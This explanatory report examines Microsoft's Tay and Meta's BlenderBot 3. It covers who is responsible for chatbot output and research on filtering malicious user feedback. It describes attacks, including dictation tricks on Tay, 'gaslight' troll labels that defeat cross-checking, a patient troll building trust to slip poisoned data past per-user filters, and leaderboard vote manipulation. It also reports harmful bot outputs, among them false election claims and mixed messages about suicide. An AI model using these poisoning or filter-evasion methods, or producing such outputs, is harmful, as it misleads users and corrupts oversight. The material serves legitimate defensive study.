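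It is harder to blame users for anything Tay may have learned from them. In *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, Scherer (2016) pointed out that it may be impossible to trace where a system picked something up, and thousands of people may each have contributed a little. Some may have taught it something bad by accident, or without knowing it was learning from them. Scherer also had some sympathy for designers, since rules of politeness vary by situation and culture, and restricting what a system learns may stop it from learning good things. But a warning label would not have deterred Tay's trolls, and Scherer expected the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems from corruption.

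### Twitter and the bot itself

Twitter hosted the posts and could perhaps have suspended the account before Microsoft withdrew the bot. It already had a serious harassment problem, but critics mostly cited its reputation as a reason to blame Microsoft for releasing Tay there. Sinders (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay is an Example of Bad Design*, called it a large oversight to put a bot on a service with a history of harassment, especially of women, and considered a bot badly designed if people can teach it to be racist.

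People also tend to blame AI systems themselves. Shank and DeSanti (2018), in *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, asked people about real cases in which an AI system did something wrong. Participants judged the AI's conduct more wrong than in cases without a violation, but they did not judge the organization, the programmer or the users more harshly. A later study, summarized in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, found that people blamed an AI more when they thought its mind was more like a human's. Microsoft gave Tay an age, a gender and a teenager's slang, which may have drawn some blame away from the company.

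Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, argues that bots should never be held responsible. Bryson accepts that a legal system could be designed to treat them as responsible, but thinks people are better off if responsibility stays with humans and companies. This is right in Tay's case, because the bot could not explain or regret a post, and blaming it would give nobody a reason to build the next bot more carefully.

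### Why Microsoft should have expected trouble

The AI developer Alex Champandard objected to blaming people who make bots: "You don't blame Photoshop for what users make!" Bryson replied that Photoshop is a tool for making things, while Tay was a finished product. If Microsoft had sold a kit for building bots and 4% of buyers had built abusive ones, it would make sense to condemn those buyers. But Tay was a single bot Microsoft had made and invited the public to talk to. The Photoshop comparison works a little better for dictated posts, since users supplied all the words, but Tay still published them from an account Microsoft ran.

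*Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) makes the fullest argument that Microsoft should have expected trouble. It defines "learning software" as any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. When ordinary software fails, its developers can usually find and fix the error, because the program stays the same after release unless they update it. Because learning software keeps changing, its developers can't be confident about how it will behave, and they may be unable to explain or quickly correct a failure.

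Miller and colleagues write that, for developers, "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". They argue that Microsoft should have anticipated that Tay might do something unexpected, even if it did not anticipate this particular attack. They had made similar arguments in 2008 and 2011. They also note that Microsoft's filters and stress tests show it knew Tay could cause harm.

There had been more specific warnings than "expect the unexpected", which doesn't tell a developer which precautions to take. Ingram mentions that people had got a Coca-Cola bot to post lines from *Mein Kampf* a year earlier. In Business Insider's *Here's why Microsoft's teen chatbot turned into a genocidal racist*, the AI expert Azeem Azhar placed Tay in a nearly two-decade tradition of online pranks that included the campaign to name a British research ship Boaty McBoatface. The operator of Cleverbot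 was already filtering what the public taught its bot. Microsoft could therefore have predicted that people would try to make Tay say terrible things, even if it could not predict how.

### What developers owe the public

Miller and colleagues want developers to control the environment in which software first learns, so that it learns good behavior and is little affected by bad input. They call for stronger laws and for something like the review boards that approve university research on human subjects. They also want developers to be open about what they don't know about a system, and to test and filter it more thoroughly than ordinary software before releasing it to the public.

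They contrast Tay with Candid, a social media platform that used learning software to score people's posts and block the worst. Candid's software could learn from conversations without posting anything itself, so a mistake would mainly affect the person whose post it blocked.

They also consider human monitoring a minimum requirement, especially in the first 24 hours, and say it would have kept all of Tay's offensive behavior from the public. This would be true only if staff had approved posts before they went out. Tay averaged 100 posts a minute, so at ten seconds per post, Microsoft would have needed about 17 people reading at once, and more at busy times. The wait would have made Tay less fun to talk to. But Microsoft could have afforded the staff for a day, or started with fewer users. Checking posts first would also have deprived the trolls of an audience and kept them from knowing whether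 their attack was working.

### Does this argument need Tay to have learned anything?

Miller and colleagues say that learning software creates an extra burden of care because it changes unpredictably. But Tay did not have to change to publish posts that users dictated, so controlling what it learned would not have prevented them.

Microsoft was responsible for Tay's posts whether or not the bot was learning from users, because the duties to test a bot and check its posts apply to any program that publishes automatically to a large audience. Microsoft has less of an excuse if Tay was not learning, because testers can find a command that always works the same way, or offensive text in the original data, much more easily than they can predict what a bot will pick up from thousands of strangers.

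The extra burden may also have applied to Microsoft. The company released Tay expecting conversations with the public to improve the chatbot, so it had reason to take the precautions that learning software needs, even if Tay had learned nothing by the time it went offline.

### Did Tay and its users act together?

In *Talking to Bots*, Neff and Nagy (2016) studied how people described Tay. They collected 1,000 tweets about the bot's actions and personality, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016. They read the tweets for recurring themes, grouped them by wording and tone, and then compared their interpretations.

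Many of these users saw Tay as a naive victim and blamed Twitter, millennials or humanity in general for corrupting it. This theme includes the idea of Tay as a mirror. One user wrote that it "just held up a mirror" to what people find engaging or funny. Others saw Tay as a threat and compared it to Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Neff and Nagy don't report how many tweets fell under each theme, so it's unclear from their study which view was more common.

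They find both views unsatisfying. In the victim theme, technology is neutral until people misuse it, while in the threat theme, people have little control over it. New America similarly criticizes the comparison of Tay to a mirror, arguing that Microsoft's design choices affected what Tay reflected. A filter, for instance, would have changed what Tay posted without changing Twitter's users.

Neff and Nagy instead propose "symbiotic agency", in which a user and Tay together could do something that neither could do alone. They start from the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of proxy agency, in which people get others to do for them what they can't do themselves. A troll could not log in to Tay's account, but could get Tay to post a slogan there. Tay, in turn, needed input from users to respond to. What users tried also depended on what they imagined Tay could do, which often differed from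 what its designers had in mind.

This describes a dictated post well. Neff and Nagy also argue that "the same code" worked well on Chinese social networks, which they take to show that behavior depends on context. That evidence is weaker, because Microsoft has not shown that Tay and XiaoIce ran the same code or had the same safeguards. Symbiotic agency also doesn't establish who is to blame, since two parties can both be necessary for a bad outcome when only one had a duty to prevent it.

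### One reply, several contributors

If everyone who talks to a bot helps shape it, it may seem that nobody in particular is responsible for what it writes. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum identified an older version of this problem, in which so many people contribute to a computer system that it becomes hard to hold any of them to account. This is one of her four barriers to accountability, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits.

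Tay made its remark about Taylor Swift and rape in a reply to two people. Ben Rubin, the founder of the app Meerkat, had started the exchange, and a reporter from MIT Technology Review had then joined in. Someone else had probably written the sentence, or parts of it, either in the text used to build Tay or in an earlier message to the bot. Microsoft's developers had built the software that selected or assembled the reply.

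Microsoft was responsible for publishing the post, even though the post may have had no single author. Microsoft chose the text that went into Tay, built the software and let it post the result unchecked. It was also the only contributor that could have blocked the post without knowing in advance who would talk to Tay or what they would say. Rubin and the reporter helped cause the post, but neither had reason to expect it. The earlier writer may deserve blame for the words but did not send them to the reporter, and may never have heard of Tay.

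Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues similarly argue that everyone involved, including the people who talked to Tay, shares responsibility for its behavior, but that only those who designed and released it must account for what it did. In their view, accountability includes preventing another failure as well as apologizing for this one.

### "Full responsibility"

In its apology, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" and also took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". The two statements are compatible, because Microsoft can be responsible for leaving Tay open to attack even though the attackers are to blame for what they did.

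But Microsoft took full responsibility only for its lack of foresight. In a radio commentary, the philosopher David Gunkel complained that the apology treated the hate speech as Tay's fault, with Microsoft as the parent apologizing for a badly behaved daughter. Bryson praised the company for owning its mistake, unlike a researcher who had recently denied responsibility for his own Twitter bots. Gunkel is right about the wording, although Microsoft also apologized for the tweets themselves.

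Microsoft could have taken responsibility for the posts without admitting that it should have foreseen each one. Goetze argues in *Mind the Gap* that computing professionals are "morally entangled" with the systems they build and, even when they are not to blame, must take responsibility for what those systems do.

The apology's account of a coordinated attack was also incomplete, since some users had only imitated others and nobody had attacked Tay in the exchange about Swift. Microsoft gave a similar explanation in February 2024, after its chatbot Copilot sent a user mixed messages about whether to commit suicide. According to Fortune (2024), the company said that people had deliberately written prompts to get around its safety systems. The user, Fraser, denied this and said there had been nothing "particularly sneaky or tricky" about his prompts.

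## How did Meta set up BlenderBot 3 to learn from the public?

Meta planned to collect conversations from the public, check them, and only then train a new model on them. Nothing people typed changed the weights of the BlenderBot 3 they were talking to. Some press reports suggested otherwise. The launch announcement, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), encouraged this mistake by describing a chatbot that "improves its skills and safety over time".

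### Earlier experiments

Meta's researchers had worked on chatbots that learn after release since at least 2019, when the company was still Facebook. That year, Hancock and colleagues tested how often their self-feeding chatbot picked the right reply out of 20. After training on 20,000 examples of people talking to each other, it was right 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 lines from satisfied partners and 60,000 corrections, all from the bot's own conversations, raised this to 39.7%. The same additions helped less when the bot started with 131,000 examples of people talking to each other, raising its accuracy from 44.7% to 46.3%.

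Corrections also helped slightly more when the bot was retrained partway through collecting them. The researchers retrained one bot after its first 20,000 corrections, then collected another 20,000 from the improved version. With both sets, it beat a bot whose 40,000 corrections all came from the original version, but by only 0.4 percentage points. The later corrections probably helped more because they addressed mistakes the bot was still making. The researchers suggested retraining more often or even updating the bot online, but left both for future work.

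In 2020 the same laboratory tried having bots learn from the public through LIGHT, its free fantasy game. A program scored how well each player's lines suited their character, and players competed on a leaderboard. On test conversations from the game, the bots picked the right reply 81.6% of the time in the first round and 87.6% in the third. Shuster and colleagues found little need to remove bad data. When they left out the lowest-scoring conversations, which players had abandoned partway, accuracy fell slightly, from 87.06% to 86.69%.

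But LIGHT was an unusually easy place to learn from the public. Its players came to act out a story and earned points for doing it well, and its bots could send only lines that the researchers had already checked. BlenderBot 3 would write its own replies about the real world, and some people might talk to it just to make it say something terrible.

### Which feedback helped most?

Before opening BlenderBot 3 to the public, Meta compared different kinds of feedback in a study with crowdworkers. Xu and colleagues asked 152 of them to list tasks for a chatbot that could search the internet, and collected 1,108 on subjects from healthy cooking to loom weaving. Crowdworkers then asked bots to help with these tasks and judged every reply. If a reply was bad, they could supply a better search query, point to the search result the bot should have used, or write a better answer. The conversation then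 continued as if the bot had responded correctly, so even a weak bot could reach the later stages of a task.

The resulting dataset, FITS (Feedback on Interactive Talk & Search), contains more than 20,000 conversations. The researchers used the first round of feedback to retrain BlenderBot 2, Meta's 2021 chatbot, in several ways. Crowdworkers then talked to each version and judged its replies.

| Feedback used to improve BlenderBot 2 | Good replies |
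|---|---|
| None | 33.2% |
| Good/bad judgments, used to choose among finished replies | 36.1% |
| Written comments on what was wrong | 37.0% |
| Good/bad judgments, used with Director | 37.8% |
| Better replies written by people | 40.3% |
| Corrections to the step that failed | 42.0% |
| Corrections to the step that failed, plus good/bad judgments used with Director | 47.0% |

The Director method steers a reply while the model is writing it. For each possible next word, the model estimates how likely the word is and whether it would lead to a reply people consider good, then combines the two estimates. By contrast, choosing among finished replies works only if at least one of them is good.

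Combining simple judgments with detailed corrections worked best, but this was risky for a public demo. Xu and colleagues warned that asking ordinary users for so much detail might drive them away.

Feedback on one model also helped another. Crowdworkers judged 64.8% of BlenderBot 3's replies good after Meta trained it on corrections to much smaller models. The figure was 43.0% for OPT-175B, the language model BlenderBot 3 was built from, when it was given just a few examples to follow. The corrections can't account for the whole difference, since Meta also trained BlenderBot 3 on many other conversations. But the result suggests that a company can keep using old feedback after it replaces the model that people were talking to.

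### Why Meta wanted the public

*BlenderBot 3*, the technical paper on the chatbot (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), gives much the same reasons for a public release as the LIGHT researchers had: conversations with paid participants are hard to collect on a large scale and may not reflect what the public wants. Meta also planned to publish the conversations. Companies with popular chatbots usually kept such data private, so outside researchers had little of it to study.

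The paper cites Tay as an example of what hostile users can do, but doesn't claim that Tay learned from them. It also warns that people might deliberately use feedback to teach a chatbot misinformation or toxic behavior. Meta had already seen some of this problem in early conversations on the website. Crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages to the smallest version of BlenderBot 3 to be bad, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. That is about 13% of all the messages, so a model that imitated users indiscriminately would have learned a good deal of abuse.

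### How BlenderBot 3 wrote a reply

BlenderBot 3's largest version had 175 billion parameters, which is another name for weights. Meta made it by training OPT-175B further, mostly on conversations. When a user sent a message, the same model carried out a series of steps, with a code in its context indicating which step to perform:

1. It decided whether to search the internet and whether to consult its stored memory.
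2. If it needed a search, it wrote a query, and the software sent this to a search engine called Mojeek. The model then copied out a useful passage from the results.
3. If it needed its memory, it picked a relevant note.
4. If it needed neither, it picked out something the conversation had already mentioned, to help keep the reply on topic.
5. It wrote the reply, with the conversation and any passage or note in its context.

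The model also wrote the notes in its memory. If a user mentioned that their cat was black, it might save "I have a black cat." Users could click on a reply to see the search behind it and look at what the bot had stored during their conversation.

None of these steps changed the weights. The technical paper's title describes an agent that "continually" learns, with an asterisk after the word. The footnote explains that Meta would retrain the model in successive large batches and that "the model is not updated online".

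Meta's launch announcement was less clear. It said that the more people interacted with the model, "the more it learns from its experiences", which sounds like online learning. It later said that Meta would collect feedback, use it to improve the model and then release the improved version. It also presented Director as part of BlenderBot 3's approach, but according to the technical paper, the released version did not use Director yet.

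BlenderBot 3 had learned from some members of the public before its launch, because its training data included lines that LIGHT's players had written years earlier.

### What happened to a user's message

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 only to adults in the United States who accepted its terms. They had to tick a box acknowledging that the bot was likely to make untrue or offensive statements, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Meta’s AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022). They also promised to report such statements and not to provoke them deliberately, though this probably didn't stop many determined trolls.

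Another box, ticked by default, let Meta share the conversation for research. Users could untick it for any conversation they did not want recorded. Meta told users not to include personal information and removed identifying details from the conversations before training on or releasing them.

BlenderBot 3 checked each user message with a safety classifier and a list of suspect words. If either flagged the message, the bot changed the subject instead of answering. Meta also prepared replies for some sensitive subjects, such as self-harm and covid. When the bot wrote its own reply, it ran the same checks before showing it to the user, and changed the subject if the reply was flagged.

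These checks addressed a weakness that had been disastrous for Tay. Someone who typed "repeat after me" and a slur would have had to get the slur past the filters in both their own message and the bot's reply. Even then, it would have appeared only in their own chat window, not on a public Twitter account, though they could still post a screenshot.

The model was not safe enough without its filters. Shuster and colleagues tested it without them, using three automated tools to look for unsafe replies. At least one tool flagged 1.1% of its replies to safe messages, but 27.8% of its replies to unsafe messages from people trying to provoke it. The paper also includes conversations in which people got past the filters. Stricter filters would have made the bot change the subject more often, which soon becomes annoying.

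Users could give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs down, they could mark the reply as off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, like spam, or bad in some other way. The bot then apologized with a prepared line and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Users' answers became data for later training.

Meta also planned to filter out or discount feedback from users who seemed hostile, and to release a retrained model only after researchers had studied whether the training had made it less safe.

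### The first weekend

Meta opened the demo on Friday, 5 August 2022. By Monday, reporters had collected many embarrassing replies. The bot told Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal that Donald Trump was still president and "always will be". Bloomberg reported that the bot also said it was "not implausible" that Jewish people controlled the economy. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) noted that the bot had claimed to be a Christian and asked someone for offensive jokes.

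The bot's replies about Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, got particular attention. Meyer (2022) reported in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* that the bot called him "a good businessman" in one conversation and "too creepy and manipulative" in another. It told the BBC that his company "exploits people for money and he doesn't care", according to Geo News (2022).

Unlike Microsoft, Meta kept its bot online. Gruber (2022), a technology blogger, found this hard to believe. He had just asked the bot who won the 2020 election, and it had answered that Trump did, "but only because of voter fraud". Meyer thought the decision was fair, because few people would want a company to build a finished product on a chatbot that still wrote such things.

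Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, replied on 8 August that the offensive responses were "painful" to see but that public demos were important for building better systems. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations. Pineau also said that users had given feedback on 260,000 of the bot's messages and flagged 0.11% of them as inappropriate. The technical paper gave an equivalent figure of 0.16%, but this was about 15 of only 9,197 messages to early users.

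These rates are low partly because most people don't report bad replies. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, had crowdworkers judge a sample of conversations from the demo's first three and a half months. Users had flagged 0.1% of the bot's messages as inappropriate, but the crowdworkers judged 1.1% to be inappropriate. At that rate, about 2,900 of the first 260,000 messages would have been inappropriate.

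In conversations containing many unsafe messages, crowdworkers judged 2.4% of the bot's replies inappropriate, while users flagged only about 0.1%. In ordinary conversations, crowdworkers judged 0.6% inappropriate and users again flagged about 0.1%. People who provoked the bot evidently seldom reported it when they succeeded, despite having promised to. User reports are therefore a poor measure of how a chatbot behaves with hostile users.

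### Where the offensive replies came from

Meta did not update BlenderBot 3's weights as people talked to it, so the replies it gave that first weekend can't have come from training on those conversations. On 8 August, Pineau described using the new conversations as something the company still had to do. Meta later trained a separate model on them, BlenderBot 3x, which it presented in June 2023.

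The more likely source is the text used to train the model before release. The Conversation explained the remarks about Zuckerberg this way, noting that Meta had trained the model on hundreds of billions of words from the internet. That text included Reddit discussions, where it is easy to find both praise and abuse of Zuckerberg. Different conversations could produce different opinions, just as a collection of public tweets could have made Tay contradict itself.

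The claim that Trump was still president could also have come from old training text or from a web search. Shuster and colleagues had found that BlenderBot 3 tended to copy from search results, including out-of-date ones. A bot that searches the web can mention current news without having learned it from users.

Users could also have led the bot toward some of its replies through the context, but this doesn't explain all of them, because Gruber had only asked who won the election. The bot's stored memory isn't a good explanation either, because its notes came from the user's own conversation, and the paper describes no way for notes from one person's conversation to reach another's.

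The filters probably missed many of these replies because they contained no obvious abuse. A safety classifier trained on toxic comments is good at catching insults, but the claim that Trump won in 2020 is false, not insulting. The bot's remark that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich" repeats an anti-Semitic theme without using a slur. Avoiding online learning could not prevent replies like these, because the model could already write them when Meta released it.

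### How long the demo ran

The data Meta released includes conversations from after 17 November 2022, so the demo was still running after that date. ParlAI's project page, *BlenderBot 3*, describes the demo as live and gives no closing date.

The demo appears to have lasted into 2023, judging by the amount of data Meta released. Of about 353,000 conversations, about 228,000 took place by 17 November. If people kept sharing conversations at the average rate of those first 105 days, the remaining 125,000 would have taken about another 58 days, until mid-January. This estimate is rough because Meta used advertising to attract users and may have changed its spending. But the demo clearly lasted for months, whereas Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day.

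## Can a learning system tell helpful users from malicious ones?

A learning system can often pick out malicious users, because someone who gives one bad label tends to give more. It does much worse with abuse that nobody in its training data has labeled correctly. Meta needed a way to identify malicious users because it planned to train on conversations with the public, and crowdworkers had judged nearly a third of users' early messages to BlenderBot 3 bad. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways to learn from a mixture of "helpers", who give sincere input, and "trolls", who give careless or malicious input.

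### The SafetyMix test

The researchers trained a safety classifier, which labels messages safe or unsafe, rather than a chatbot. Some of its training labels came from trolls. Each run of this test, called SafetyMix, used 200 training messages with about 20 users, half of them helpers and half trolls. The researchers then tested the classifier on 900 safe and 100 unsafe messages with correct labels. They gave the two kinds equal weight, so a classifier that labeled every message safe would have an error rate of 50%, not 10%.

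The users were imaginary, but their messages had been written by crowdworkers for *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019). Some crowdworkers wrote things that would not be acceptable in a friendly conversation with a stranger. Others had to write something unsafe that an existing classifier would mark safe, so they disguised the abuse. In samples of 100 messages of each kind, 13% of the ordinary unsafe messages contained profanity, but none of the disguised ones did. The disguised messages more often used negation (23% against 12%) and figurative language (19% against 11%). For instance, calling people "snakes hiding in the grass" insults them without using an offensive word.

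Ju and colleagues divided these messages among the imaginary users and changed some labels to imitate several kinds of troll:

- Standard trolls send ordinary messages and give the wrong label 80% of the time.
- Master trolls do the same with messages that are hard to classify.
- Lazy trolls label at random 80% of the time, so about half of those labels are right by luck.
- Safe trolls mark everything safe.
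- Unsafe trolls mark everything unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls send only disguised unsafe messages and mark them all safe.

With standard trolls, about 80 of the 200 labels were wrong. A classifier trained on all 200 had an error rate of 31%, compared with 4% when every user was a helper.

### Checking messages and checking users

A filter has to find the wrong labels without being told which they are. Ju and colleagues did this by using one part of the data to check another:

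1. Divide the training messages into several groups.
2. Set one group aside and train a model on the others.
3. Have that model label the group it did not train on, and compare its labels with the users'.
4. Repeat this for every group.
5. Remove the messages on which the model and the user disagree, and train the final classifier on the rest.

Comparing the labels on similar messages works when most of them are right, because a wrong one then stands out. With standard trolls, 60% of all labels are right, and removing the disputed messages cut the error rate from 31% to 19%. Reversing the disputed labels instead cut it only to 23%, probably because a mistaken reversal adds a wrong label, while a mistaken removal only loses a message.

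One disagreement is weak evidence that a user is a troll, since the checking model makes mistakes too. If the model is right 70% of the time, it will disagree with 30% of a helper's labels and 62% of a standard troll's. A filter that removes every disputed message would then lose 30% of the helpers' messages and still let through 38% of the trolls'. A filter that checks ten messages from each user and flags anyone with at least five disagreements would flag about 87% of the trolls and only 15% of the helpers, if the model's mistakes are independent.

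Even so, removing every message from the flagged users gave an error rate of 23%, worse than checking messages one at a time. Standard trolls label a fifth of their messages correctly, and with only 200 messages to learn from, the classifier needed those correct examples too. The best method removed the users with the most disagreements and then removed disputed messages from everyone else. Its error rate was 12%, compared with 8% given perfect knowledge of the trolls' bad data.

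The combined method caught 83% of the bad messages, while checking messages alone caught 68%, but only 54% of what the combined method removed was bad. If 80 labels were wrong to begin with, the combined method would have left roughly 14 wrong labels among 77 messages, and checking messages alone would have left about 26 among 105. The classifier did better with the smaller, cleaner set.

| Error rate with each method | Helpers only | Standard trolls | Master trolls | Safe trolls | Unsafe trolls | Lazy trolls | Gaslight trolls |
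|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 29% | 21% | 22% | 16% | 21% |
| Remove messages | 5% | 19% | 18% | 20% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Remove users | 6% | 23% | 23% | 20% | 21% | 13% | 38% |
| Remove users and messages | 5% | 12% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Soft per-user score | 4% | 15% | 14% | 17% | 21% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% | 5% |

When there were no trolls, the combined method raised the error rate by only one percentage point, so a company would lose little by using it as a precaution.

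### Weighing a message against its author's record

The soft per-user score keeps or drops each message separately but takes the author's other messages into account. Each message first gets a score of its own, which is the probability that the checking model gives to the user's label. If a user marks a message safe and the model puts the chance that it is safe at 55%, the message scores 0.55. The filter then calculates:

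score = α × (the message's own score) + (1 − α) × (the average score of the author's other messages)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the message itself counts. The filter removes any message that scores below a threshold. The researchers tune both α and the threshold.

With α and the threshold both set to 0.5, the filter drops the doubtful message that scored 0.55 if its author's other messages average 0.15, because the combined score is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.35. If they average 0.90, the combined score is 0.725, and the message stays.

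Ju and colleagues describe α inconsistently. In their formula, setting α to 0 ignores the message itself and leaves only the user's record, but they later write that α = 0 turns the method back into checking each message alone. The technical paper on BlenderBot 3 probably explains the discrepancy. In it, Shuster and colleagues describe the score as the message's own score plus α times the sum of the user's other scores, so α = 0 does leave only the message. The experiments may have used that version.

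The difference between a sum and an average matters because a sum grows with every message a user sends, while an average doesn't reward people for posting more. Taken literally, the sum would give a troll with 60 other messages averaging 0.15 a total of 9, and a helper with nine other messages averaging 0.90 only 8.1.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, combine the same two kinds of evidence using probability theory. Their method trains language models on preferences, which people give by choosing the better of two replies. It estimates each person's reliability, r, as the average probability that their choices are correct. If the model gives a choice probability p, then:

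probability that the choice is correct = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r))

For a doubtful choice with p = 0.55, this gives 0.18 if the person's reliability is 0.15 and 0.92 if it is 0.90. Both are more decisive than the 0.35 and 0.725 above. If a choice is probably wrong, the method counts it mostly as a vote for the other reply, so it can learn something even from a person who is usually wrong.

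RE-PO raised models' win rates by up to 7 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions. But the proof that it correctly estimates how reliable people are assumes the model's predictions already match people's true preferences. A model that has learned from many trolls would not meet that condition.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) also estimates reliability, using cases where several people judged the same pair of replies and disagreed. This method suits paid annotation better than a public chatbot, where usually only one person sees each reply.

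### Why disguised abuse defeats the filters

When the trolls sent only disguised unsafe messages and marked them safe, every user-based filter raised the classifier's error rate, from 21% without a filter to between 28% and 38%.

Cross-checking fails on disguised unsafe messages because the training data contains no correct labels for them. The helpers in the test sent only ordinary messages, so every disguised unsafe message came from a troll who had marked it safe. A model trained on some of these messages learns to label them safe. When it checks the others, its labels match the trolls' labels, which makes the trolls look reliable.

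The filter that checked messages one at a time caught only 12% of the bad messages, and only 29% of the messages it removed were bad. If trolls sent 100 out of 200 messages, it would remove about 12 of theirs and 29 from helpful users.

Dinan and colleagues had already found that classifiers need correctly labeled examples of disguised abuse. They scored classifiers out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed abuse and false alarms. A classifier trained on three rounds of ordinary unsafe messages scored 41.8 on disguised ones. Training on correctly labeled disguised messages raised the score to 67.6.

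In one SafetyMix experiment, removing whole users got rid of 63% of the gaslight trolls' messages and none of the helpers', yet the error rate rose from 21% to 38%. Removing only bad data should have helped, as it did when the researchers removed all of it. Ju and colleagues don't explain the increase. One possible cause is the 24 extra messages they used to decide when to stop training. Trolls had mislabeled some of those too, which may have favored a classifier that called nearly everything safe.

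Cross-checking needs honest labels to outnumber dishonest ones. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, tested this with simulated experts who compared pairs of action sequences. Their method gives each expert a trust value. It uses the answers of experts with positive values, ignores those of experts with values near zero, and reverses those of experts with negative values. With ten experts, the method learned the right ranking about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones. When the numbers were equal, it did little better than chance, and when adversaries were the majority, it learned the ranking backwards. Reversing both the ranking and all the trust values fits the experts' answers equally well, so only the majority can decide between the two versions.

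SafetyMix suggests that an honest majority overall is not enough. Gaslight trolls were half of the users, but they supplied all the disguised unsafe messages, so the labels on those messages were all wrong. A small group could do the same to a real chatbot by concentrating on a subject other users rarely mention.

A company can help a learning system tell helpful users from malicious ones by independently checking some of the data. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) points out that if half the data is false and has the same pattern as the true half, but shifted, the data alone can't show which half is true. A small set of verified examples can settle it, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. For a chatbot, trusted staff could label a few hundred messages, including disguised abuse.

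*CleanRM* (2026) applies this idea to reward models, combining a large amount of noisy feedback with a few clean examples. In its published examples, chatbots trained with ordinary reward models gave harmful answers to prompts designed to get around safety rules, while the chatbot trained with CleanRM refused. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often the method works.

### A small test with BlenderBot 3's users

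Ju and colleagues also tried their approach on 527 messages that members of the public had sent to BlenderBot 3 in 81 conversations. Three crowdworkers judged whether each message was a good response, and the majority decided. The researchers then compared checking each message alone with using the soft per-user score to find the bad ones. The soft score did better at several settings of α, which they show in a graph without giving an overall figure.

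The researchers liken this test to the one with gaslight trolls, because BlenderBot 3's users had not labeled their own messages and the researchers treated every message as marked safe. Unlike in that test, however, the scores came from a safety classifier that Dinan and colleagues had already trained on reliable labels, so BlenderBot 3's users could not corrupt it. This probably explains why taking the user into account helped here.

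The test was also limited because the crowdworkers counted off-topic and nonsensical messages as bad, and a safety classifier isn't designed to detect those. The researchers only tried to find bad messages, so the test doesn't show whether a chatbot would learn better from the rest.

Later work at Meta gives stronger evidence that filtering real conversations helps. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* describes a model trained to prefer its own replies after it had rewritten them in light of what users said next. Without quality filtering, this training improved the model by only 2.5 and 3.3 points on two sets of tests. Using an existing reward model to discard poor rewrites and other low-quality examples raised the gains to 23.4 and 17.7 points. This filtering removed ordinary low-quality data as well as hostile input, so the difference doesn't show how much harm trolls had done.

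### New accounts and patient trolls

A filter that relies on a user's record has only one message to judge when a new user first writes. SafetyMix gave every user about ten messages and did not test trolls who keep opening new accounts. The Meta researchers who studied real conversations left out anyone with fewer than three, mainly because they needed enough text to infer a person's preferences. A similar rule would slow down a troll with many accounts, but it would also exclude sincere newcomers.

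A patient troll could get a malicious message past the filter by building up a good record first. If a user's other messages average 0.90 and a malicious one scores 0.30, the combined score with α = 0.5 is 0.60, which passes a threshold of 0.5. The main SafetyMix results don't cover this case, since the standard trolls mislabeled 80% of their messages. One person who gets past the filter can do lasting damage. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that a few hundred ratings from one ordinary user could change what a model told everyone, and called for stronger defences.

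Sites that rank chatbots by public vote have the same problem. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) studies defences for one of them, Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two anonymous replies. Limiting each account's votes forces an attacker to open more accounts, and requiring a login tied to a phone number or an existing social media profile makes each account more expensive.

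The site can also compare each person's votes with those of ordinary users. In simulations, this exposed attackers who voted randomly whenever the model they wanted to promote was not among the choices, but missed those who followed the public rankings instead. Publishing slightly altered rankings exposed this second group too, but made the rankings less accurate for everyone. These defenses could make an attack more expensive, but a well-funded attacker could still hire many real people to vote.

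### Learning again and again

Ju and colleagues trained each classifier once, so they did not establish whether errors would build up or correct themselves if a system kept learning from its users. Errors could build up because a model trained on some bad labels may then help check the next batch.

Kongsilp's nightly retraining experiments, which covered 127 simulated runs, some lasting a year, give some idea of what might happen. Across 97 two-week runs, models that trained on a larger share of failed attempts usually ended up worse (rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship).

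Filtering too much can also harm a model, even if the remaining data is clean. One strict filter kept four of five models close to the results of a perfect judge for two weeks. By day 60, they had declined to the level of models that judged their own work, probably because the filter had accepted too few examples. These experiments simulated misleading users, but not malicious ones.

A method that copes with careless users may still fail against hostile ones. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports that its method still worked when users' follow-up messages were noisy or irrelevant, but warns that users could exploit continual updates to make a model unsafe. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes a lack of defences against people who deliberately reverse labels in stored preference data, and proposes a defence against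 attackers who can reverse only a limited number of labels.

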